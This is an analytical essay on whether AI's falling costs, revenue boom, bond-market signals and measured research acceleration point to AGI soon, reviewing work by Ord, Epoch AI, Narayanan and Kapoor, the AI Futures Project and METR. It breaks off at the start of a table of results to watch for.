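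Some of the apparent progress in AI comes from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. The slowdown was much smaller in competition mathematics and programming. Their figures for the rising cost of record scores are based on only five to seven models per benchmark.

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that such spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

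Spending on AI can rise even as the technology gets more efficient, because people buy more of something useful when it gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much work. But a buyer who always switches to the newest model may never save money.

### What an agent costs per hour of human work

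Longer time horizons would matter less if the cost of using agents rose faster than the length of the tasks they can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed checking this by dividing the cost of a task at an agent's 50% time horizon by the number of hours a person would need for it. If an agent costs $10 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, it costs $5 an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

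Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows as it spends more. Extra spending helps a lot at first, but eventually hardly at all. He calls the point where an agent is cheapest per hour its sweet spot. At that point, xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limits of their ability, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350, for tasks it would fail half the time.

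Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He cautions that the chart covers few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models are estimates that may be several times too high.

Epoch AI replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release, and so missed how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs $350 an hour would cost less than $120 in six to eight months. That delay is short for most businesses, although it would recur with each new level of ability.

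A more basic problem is that METR's chart plots the most an agent may spend on any one task, but agents spend less on most tasks. An agent with a limit of $100 might finish typical two-hour tasks for $5 and use the full $100 only on a few eight-hour ones. Its successes on those long tasks help raise its overall horizon to two hours. Ord's method then divides $100 by two hours to get $50 an hour, although the typical two-hour task costs $2.50 an hour.

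METR's task-by-task data suggest that successful attempts near a model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would be paid, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. These costs are estimated from token counts, and agents may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. But capping an agent's spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slows the growth in time horizons, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's conclusion.

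When an AI agent costs 3% as much as an engineer, its price is often a small part of the total cost. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $240 for a two-hour task, so one attempt by the agent costs about $7. If half of its attempts fail, it needs two on average, for about $14. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to check each attempt, checking adds $80, for a total of $94. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would reduce that only to $81. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly objected that the full cost of finished work, including retries and human approval, falls much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score.

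### Whether companies sell AI below cost

AI companies could be using investors' money to keep prices low, as eToys did. Nils Lehr, another reader, asked Roodman and Bye how much of the price decline this explained.

A subsidy could explain only a limited part of a decline this large. A price that falls 13-fold a year for three years ends up about 2,200 times lower. If companies charged the full cost at the start and only half of it at the end, their costs would still have fallen about 1,100-fold, or 10-fold a year. Even if they charged only a tenth of the cost at the end, their costs would have fallen 6-fold a year. To explain most of the fall, the subsidy would have to grow many times larger every year.

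Anthropic's accounts are the best direct evidence. Nolan reports that its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter of 2026 to 15% in the third, mainly because its short-term computing was expensive. Sales still more than covered its running costs and most of its other expenses. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* had reported in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. AI companies have therefore been able to cut the price of a given ability even while some of their computing became more expensive.

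Price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter, or 3.4% of what revenue would otherwise have been. With the same usage and no reductions, its adjusted margin would have been about 18%, so it was not selling at a loss to win customers. The 3.4% is also much smaller than the 47% quarterly fall in the price of reaching a fixed score. Most customers probably take the improvement as a better model at a similar price rather than as a lower bill.

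A company can have a positive average margin and still lose money on some products. Anthropic may lose money on heavy Claude users who pay a flat monthly fee and make up the difference from businesses that pay by the token. OpenAI's large losses could include more subsidy, but they also include the cost of research and free use of ChatGPT, so they do not show whether OpenAI charges its paying customers too little.

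Prices for open-weight models provide a check that does not depend on either company's accounts. An independent host pays nothing to develop the model and competes with other hosts of the same model, so it has little reason to sell at a loss for long. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching a given score with open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on Mock AIME. These figures exclude free models, which were probably promotions, and models that were worse value than earlier ones. When the worse-value models were included, the fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2-fold a year, with a confidence interval that includes no change. The narrower sample is the better guide to the lowest price available, but the result depends heavily on which models are included.

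Hosts' prices also leave out the cost of training, which the model's developer has paid. If developers stopped giving models away, hosts could keep running the old ones cheaply but would have no new ones to offer.

### How far AI meets the constant-quality test

AI comfortably passes the test of falling cost for answering benchmark questions. The open-weight trend, a price decline of about 4.6-fold a year, is the safest figure because it leaves out most of the effect of shrinking margins and subsidies. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 2.2-fold, means the price falls by more than half each year, almost as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. Roodman and Bye have rougher evidence that rapid declines go back to late 2021, so this is more than a brief price war.

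The evidence on cost is weaker for complete pieces of work. Agents seem to be cheap compared with people on tasks that software can grade, but nobody has published a long record of what it costs to get ordinary work done to a standard a client would accept, including failed attempts and checking. The Remote Labor Index already has a fixed set of freelance projects and human judges. It could measure how fast the cost of finished work is falling if it also reported what each new agent spent per accepted project and how long people took to check the results.

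## Why a real boom does not by itself mean AGI is near

By late 2026, AI was improving quickly and getting cheaper, and customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic about $27 billion a quarter for it. Many people go straight from facts like these to a conclusion about AGI:

1. AI is improving, and people use it and pay for it.
2. Therefore AGI is near.

To conclude from a real boom that AGI is near, one must also assume that AI's present path of improvement leads to AGI and will get there soon. Electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 2000s were also improving, widely used and paid for. Both changed how people work, but neither came close to replacing most human work.

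The comparison with electricity shows that a real boom is not enough to establish that AGI is near, but it doesn't rule that out. Better generators did not bring electricity any closer to doing a lawyer's job, whereas AI developers are trying to automate intellectual work. The best evidence of whether AGI is near is therefore how AI's abilities are changing, and revenue is evidence only to the extent that it reflects those changes.

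### Progress and diffusion

Revenue can grow because a technology gets better or because more people adopt the existing version (diffusion). Suppose 10 million programmers would each eventually pay $2,000 a year for a coding assistant. If the share paying for it rises from 5% to 15% to 45%, revenue triples twice, from $1 billion to $9 billion, even though the product hasn't changed. It can't triple a third time, because the whole market is worth only $20 billion.

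Adoption often follows an S-curve, in which growth is fast at first and slows as the market fills. In the simplest version,

growth rate = *k*(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of eventual customers who have already bought the product and *k* is the growth rate at the very beginning. When a tenth of the customers have bought it, growth is still at 90% of its original rate. Early revenue therefore reveals very little about how large the market will become.

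Growth curves are often a series of S-curves stacked on top of each other (You and Bye). OpenAI earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from GPT-3. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue more than tenfold in 2023, to a run rate of $1 billion, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents started another surge around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That surge may fade too, unless agents become able to handle large projects or most office work. Much of the recent growth could belong to a single curve, because engineering teams account for almost three-quarters of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

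AI could also become an enormous industry without getting much better. You and Bye think that if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if its abilities stop improving then.

Their article also contains a good argument on the other side. If revenue tripled every year from $100 billion, it would reach $73 trillion in six years, which is close to the size of the world economy. Either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy. You and Bye don't offer this as a forecast, but it helps show when revenue would become strong evidence. Programmers alone could plausibly support an industry that earns $100 billion a year, but not $10 trillion.

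### Slow adoption and learning by doing

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will change society gradually over decades, as electricity did. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones.

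*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. It also cites a survey of American doctors in which about 11% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and about 12% did in 2024.

Some researchers find that AI often speeds up a part of the work that was not the bottleneck. Suppose a new drug takes two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval. If AI made the laboratory work instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years. Steam power also had a slow start. According to an article in the IMF's magazine, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain gained little from it until after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

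"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, mainly argues that the effects of AI will be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly, though people often treat it as an argument that AGI is far away. A reader could accept that the effects will be slow and still expect AGI within five years if they define AGI by what a machine can do, but not if they define it by how much human work machines have actually taken over.

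Slow adoption would also delay advances in AI's abilities if AI has to learn by doing, as Narayanan argued in slides for a World Bank conference. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central difference between Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers depend on what they learn from real use, so their progress can't get far ahead of their customers' use of AI.

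Most tests of AI would miss a weakness in learning on the job. An employee might need ten hours to write the first monthly report and three hours to write the twelfth. An AI agent that needs the equivalent of four hours every time would look much better in a test against new employees, but would be slower than this employee by the end of the year. METR's time horizons compare AI with people who are new to each problem, so they mostly measure performance on the first report. GPT-6 Astra's improvement at unfamiliar puzzles suggests that developers can train a model to learn faster without deploying it in a workplace, although a puzzle takes far less time to master than a job.

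### AI that speeds up AI research

A strong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI developers don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their products. Hospitals might take 20 years to reorganise around AI, but a frontier lab can use a new model as soon as it works, and programming and research are the work it needs most. AI's heavy dependence on revenue from coding then looks less like a weakness, because programming is among the most useful kinds of work for building better AI.

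METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The best models have since reached time horizons of about a working week, and Kwa's best guess is that AI has multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5.

That does not make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a formula that allows for both:

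yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × (E¹⁻ᵅ × Lᵅ)^λ

A is the efficiency of today's algorithms, E is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour. The exponent α is labour's share of the work. If α is ½ and λ is 1, raising L 2.5-fold makes algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast (√2.5). The boost then fades, because a positive β means each further percentage gain is harder to find. Progress stays at the higher speed only if the amount of research AI can do keeps growing.

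Better algorithms might well produce AI systems that are better at research, which would then find still better algorithms. If this loop were strong enough, progress could accelerate without any more chips, an outcome called a software-only singularity. Whether this can happen depends largely on how far researchers can substitute thought for experiments. Kaplan's view that computing is perhaps the most important resource for AI research is a reason for doubt, but Kaplan did not estimate α.

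Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that AI was nowhere near improving itself in this way. They doubted that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, since a better design can't remove obstacles outside the machine, but admitted they were more likely to be wrong if AI did start improving itself. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was telling machine-learning researchers to take the possibility seriously. He defended the "normal technology" view as correct unless AI breaks with past trends, for example by improving itself. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society.

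*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects would not show that AI will resemble earlier technologies later on. The objection is sound, because people who expect AGI soon also expect gradual effects at first. But engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off runaway progress, so AI helping to build AI isn't enough to cause it. AI's help would also have to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder.

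### How money becomes progress

AI developers use revenue and money from confident investors to buy computing power and train better models, which bring in more revenue. The boom is therefore partly a cause of AI progress as well as a sign of it. Even investors who overestimate AI's profits can speed up its progress, because a lab can train a model with their money whether or not they get it back.

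Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out how much progress depends on this spending. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. In their main version, they also assume that better algorithms come only from experimental computing, which rules out a software-only singularity. Both time horizons and computing had grown at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. From this they derive

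growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of computing

where *c* is a constant. If computing grows at half its former rate, so does the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory with two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained in much the same way but with different amounts of computation. The theory predicts that plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training computation should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, and 95% when they adjusted for how efficiently developers had split computation between model size and training data. They do not consider this decisive, because it comes from only two families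 and the lines may flatten at the top. They also estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

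These dates already look too late. A working month is about 167 hours, two doublings away from the present horizon of about 40 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2027.

The recent speed-up is also some evidence against the theory. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold, which is almost twice the exponential rate. If the theory is right, growth in computing should have accelerated just as much. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing grew threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which implies roughly four- to sixfold growth in computing once cheaper chips are included. That is probably not enough to explain the speed-up, so better training methods or differences between METR's sets of tasks may account for the rest.

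A crash could delay AGI even if the link between computing and progress is looser. Suppose a lab's computing had been growing fourfold a year and its horizon tenfold, but after a crash its computing only doubles each year. The exponential growth rate of computing has halved, so under the formula the horizon's growth rate halves too, to about 3.2-fold a year (√10). Reaching a horizon 100 times longer would then take four years instead of two.

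The slowdown would probably not begin at once, because companies would finish many of the data centres they had started and install chips they had already ordered. Computing capacity could therefore keep growing for a year or two. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could also keep investing profits from their other businesses if they still believed in the technology. OpenAI would be in more trouble, because investors cover about half its costs.

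A glut of cheap chips might help some researchers at first, but it would not support AI research for long because, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* notes, chips lose most of their value within a few years.

If computing stopped growing, researchers could still improve their algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, with labour left out and β equal to 1, algorithms would then improve by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. After funding for neural networks collapsed around 1970, progress was slow for years, but the approach later succeeded. A crash in the 2020s could likewise postpone AGI without making it less feasible.

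### What interest rates reveal

Interest rates could offer a market forecast of AGI that doesn't depend on which AI companies make money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Borrowers would have to offer more to persuade either group to lend. In a standard model,

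real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ*g* + *p*

Here ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *p* is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect 2% growth with no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If they expect AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate is 11%. If they expect growth to stay at 2% but see a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8%.

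*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for high interest rates. If the wealthiest households will control most of the AI labour, everyone has a reason to compete for wealth before that labour arrives, which could push one-year rates to 10–16%.

In an earlier version of their argument, from January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it. Low rates support the first conclusion only if bond investors knew more about AI than most of them probably did two months after ChatGPT appeared.

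Long-term interest rates also change little in response to a small chance of AGI. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within 30 years AI will make money worthless, by bringing either extinction or unlimited plenty. A bond that pays $100 after 30 years is then worth 10% less, which raises its yearly yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by about 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors were not confident of AGI, but they don't show that investors had dismissed it.

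Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) discusses the objection that different kinds of economic growth could affect interest rates differently. If growth gives people more of what they already have, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If it brings new products, such as a treatment that adds 20 years of life, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall.

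Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

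To check whether this was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi picked 30 random dates, with the same number in each year, and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. After correcting for testing many bonds, they found that the probability of such a large result by chance was about 4% for a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% for 30 days either side. A different test, which made no assumption about how companies time their releases, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

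They also divided the releases by how the median AGI forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, changed around each one. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when the forecast moved earlier, which is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts.

Under the standard model, with γ equal to 2, the average release implies a fall of 0.049 percentage points a year in expected consumption growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The growth figure is hard to believe, because thirty such revisions would lower expected growth by almost 1.5 points a year at a time when AI was doing better than most people had predicted.

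Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might make investors richer while leaving households that rely on safe bonds worse off. Its gains might also go mostly to wealthy people, who save more and buy more bonds. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of their paper, found that bond yields rose around releases of open-weight models and fell around releases of closed ones. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

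Faster growth could also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an article written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, uses official US budget estimates to show how. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue but save only $43 billion on mandatory programmes such as pensions and health care. Faster growth would instead raise revenue by much more than spending. By the article's calculation, an extra 0.1 points a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. Good news about AI could therefore lower bond yields. The benefit would be smaller if Congress used the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did with the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

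That mechanism is plausible, but it may not explain most of the fall in yields. The article reports that the gap between yields on government bonds and on the safest corporate bonds widened only slightly around the releases, so those corporate yields must have fallen nearly as much as government yields. Lower expected inflation could reduce both, but it would not explain the fall in yields on inflation-protected bonds.

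News about transformative AI moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI, and Andrews and Farboodi conclude from this that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. But if good news about AI can lower interest rates, low rates are not a reliable sign that investors think AGI is far away.

### Treating a crash as proof of long timelines

People who reject the argument that a boom means AGI is near can still wrongly conclude from a crash that AGI must be far away. Shares in a new technology often crash whether or not the technology succeeds. AI revenue could rise 80% in a year and still disappoint investors who had bought shares expecting 150%.

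Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and puts the probability of a crash in AI shares at 50% if AGI is near and 65% if it is far. After a crash, the probability that AGI is far rises from 50% to 57% (0.65 ÷ 1.15). Without a crash, it falls to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). Anyone who would lengthen their timeline a lot after a crash should therefore also have shortened it while prices held up.

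A forecaster may still have good reason to lengthen a timeline after a crash, because AI developers might have less money for computing. The change should depend on how far investment falls, not share prices. If shares halve but the largest companies keep building data centres at the same pace, there may be hardly any delay. By late November 2026 some AI shares had lost half their value, but the biggest spenders had not yet cut their investment. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

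## Evidence that would support or weaken short timelines

The reasoning about crashes works for any news about AI. An observation supports a short timeline only as far as it is likelier if AGI is near than if AGI is far. Bayes' rule states this as

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is far. An observation with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's timeline, however impressive it is.

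Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and considers two events that might happen in the next two years. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| What might happen | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio | New probability if it happens | New probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue triples | 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 36% | 24% |
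| AI takes over research at a frontier lab, and progress does not slow | 40% | 4% | 10 | 81% | 21% |

Tripled revenue shifts the odds little because it could easily happen whether timelines are short or long. Successful automation of AI research shifts them a lot, but only if the 4% chance of seeing it under long timelines is about right. Someone who thinks AI could run a lab's experiments and still be poor at most other work might put that chance at 20%. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and the forecaster's 30% probability of short timelines would rise only to 46%.

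Forecasters should write down such probabilities before they know the result, since it is easy to believe afterwards that they had expected it. They also shouldn't multiply the two ratios, because a lab that had automated its research would probably earn more too, and multiplying would count the same success twice.

### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the most detailed forecasts, tracks several milestones. It was published by the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*. The first milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. The milestone closest to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

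The December 2025 version of the model started from METR's time horizons. Its users extended the trend and guessed how long a horizon an automated coder would need. The model then adjusted the date for slower growth in computing and staff, AI's help with its own development, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Once an automated coder exists, progress in the model depends mainly on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The AI Futures Project wrote that data supported only some of the model's values and that the rest were intuitive guesses.

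That version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's help with research. The forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

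Part of that shift came from new measurements, which showed horizons doubling faster than the two had assumed. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder in August, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. They preferred the second. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so its simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

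time left = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speed-up for an automated coder. These estimates put the automated coder 21 months later, in May 2028. If the August 2026 speed-up had been only 1.04-fold, roughly his lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

The evidence for such a short doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported a 1.25x speed-up with a September 2025 model and a 4x speed-up with one that Anthropic began using internally at most seven months later. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of AI use in one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that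 the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

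### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that one of them could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, needs only eight. Its main equation is

yearly improvement in *S* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))ᵅ × *C*ᶻ × *S*¹⁻ᵝ

*S* is the efficiency of algorithms, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and *z* set how much labour and computing contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

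People work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do half of the tasks, researchers can put twice as much effort into the other half. If it can do 99%, they can put 100 times as much effort into the remaining 1%. Research speeds up by less than that because it also needs computing. If α, the exponent on effort, is 0.2, research goes 2.5 times faster (100^0.2).

Better algorithms and more computing in turn raise *f* along an S-curve. Kwa assumed that the two combined would have to increase between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to move automation from 50% to 73%. The model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. That date depends mostly on how fast *f* rises and on β, both hard to measure. Kwa called the inputs "basically educated guesses", and could not usefully test the model on earlier years because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

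| Input | Value used | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks AI can do | METR's time horizons | Measurement, with wide error ranges |
| Growth in computing | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slower | Estimates of recent growth, then assumption |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 5-fold a year | Uncertain estimates from past models |
| Share of AI research AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | Judgement |
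| Horizon an automated coder needs | 1 year at 80% success | Kokotajlo's judgement |
| Speed-up an automated coder gives | 20-fold | Kokotajlo's judgement |

The measured inputs describe present AI reasonably well. Predicting a date from them also requires a judgement about how much better AI must get to do the job, and no one can check that judgement until an AI does it. Kwa still expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. That claim is too strong, because a reasonable modeller could assume that some research tasks will take much longer to automate than others.

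### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most important new evidence in 2026 came from a direct attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

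METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

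The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Twice as many points a year also doesn't necessarily mean twice as much useful progress. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

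Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers' productivity must have far more than doubled. Suppose half of earlier progress came from more training computing and half from better algorithms. If training computing keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total progress (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). If labour and experimental computing matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers' labour must become nine times as productive (3²). Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

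Those figures clash with two other estimates. Kwa's best guess for the second quarter was a gain of about 2.5 times, which by Cotra's reasoning would speed up overall progress only about 1.3 times. Kwa's timelines model also gives labour less weight. Even with α at 0.35, the top of its range, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take 23 times as much labour. AI's help may have grown quickly between spring and October, labour may matter more than Kwa assumed, or the true acceleration may be smaller than METR's central estimate.

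The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from the report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

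A result that was so unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt the model, but also to check the measurement. With METR's alternative figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so a speed-up of about 1.3 would have surprised him much less.

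Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the trend in speed-ups reported by staff, and another extends Anthropic's own figures for the share of research tasks it has automated. Most of the methods use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so these forecasters' shorter timelines add little evidence for a reader who has already shortened a timeline because of METR's report.

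### Extending the revenue trend

A cruder method is to extrapolate AI revenue growth until revenue rivals the size of the world economy. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project started with revenue of about $20 billion, extrapolated growth of 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. A similar calculation by You and Bye triples revenue every year for six years, and they call it very naive. The table starts from their figure of $105 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026.

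| Yearly growth | When revenue would reach $100 trillion |
|---|---|
| 7.5-fold, the rate in early to mid-2026 | Start of 2030 |
| 4.7-fold, as in 2025 | Early 2031 |
| 3-fold | Late 2032 |
| 2-fold | Mid-2036 |
| 1.5-fold | 2043 |

The date depends almost entirely on whether growth slows. You and Bye describe a typical slowdown, in which growth falls from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, then to 20–30%. On that path, revenue would be $315 billion in August 2027 and about $1.2 trillion in 2030. Steady tripling would also bring revenue to $315 billion in August 2027, so reaching that figure would hardly distinguish the two paths. Tripling again by August 2028 would be more informative, and tripling from a trillion dollars even more so.

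The AI Futures Project's August model links revenue to automation instead of to world output. The project found that a leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about a year of progress at the recent pace. It extended that relationship to guess how much the developer would be earning when it built an automated coder. The project expects revenue growth to slow soon, so it assumes growth of 5- to 7-fold a year. At sixfold growth, an automated coder would be 15 months away if it required ten times today's revenue, and 31 months away if it required 100 times.

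No one knows which multiple is right, or whether any particular revenue marks the milestone. The model also has the problem Sahal identified in experience curves. Revenue and capability both rose steadily over the same few years, so a close fit can't show how much revenue would grow if AI improved but fewer new customers were left. The authors acknowledge leaving out other causes of revenue growth, such as developers' profit margins and the share of computing they use to serve customers.

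### Results to watch for

Five measurements would separate a short timeline from a long one better than total revenue does.

| What to measure | Would support a short timeline | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
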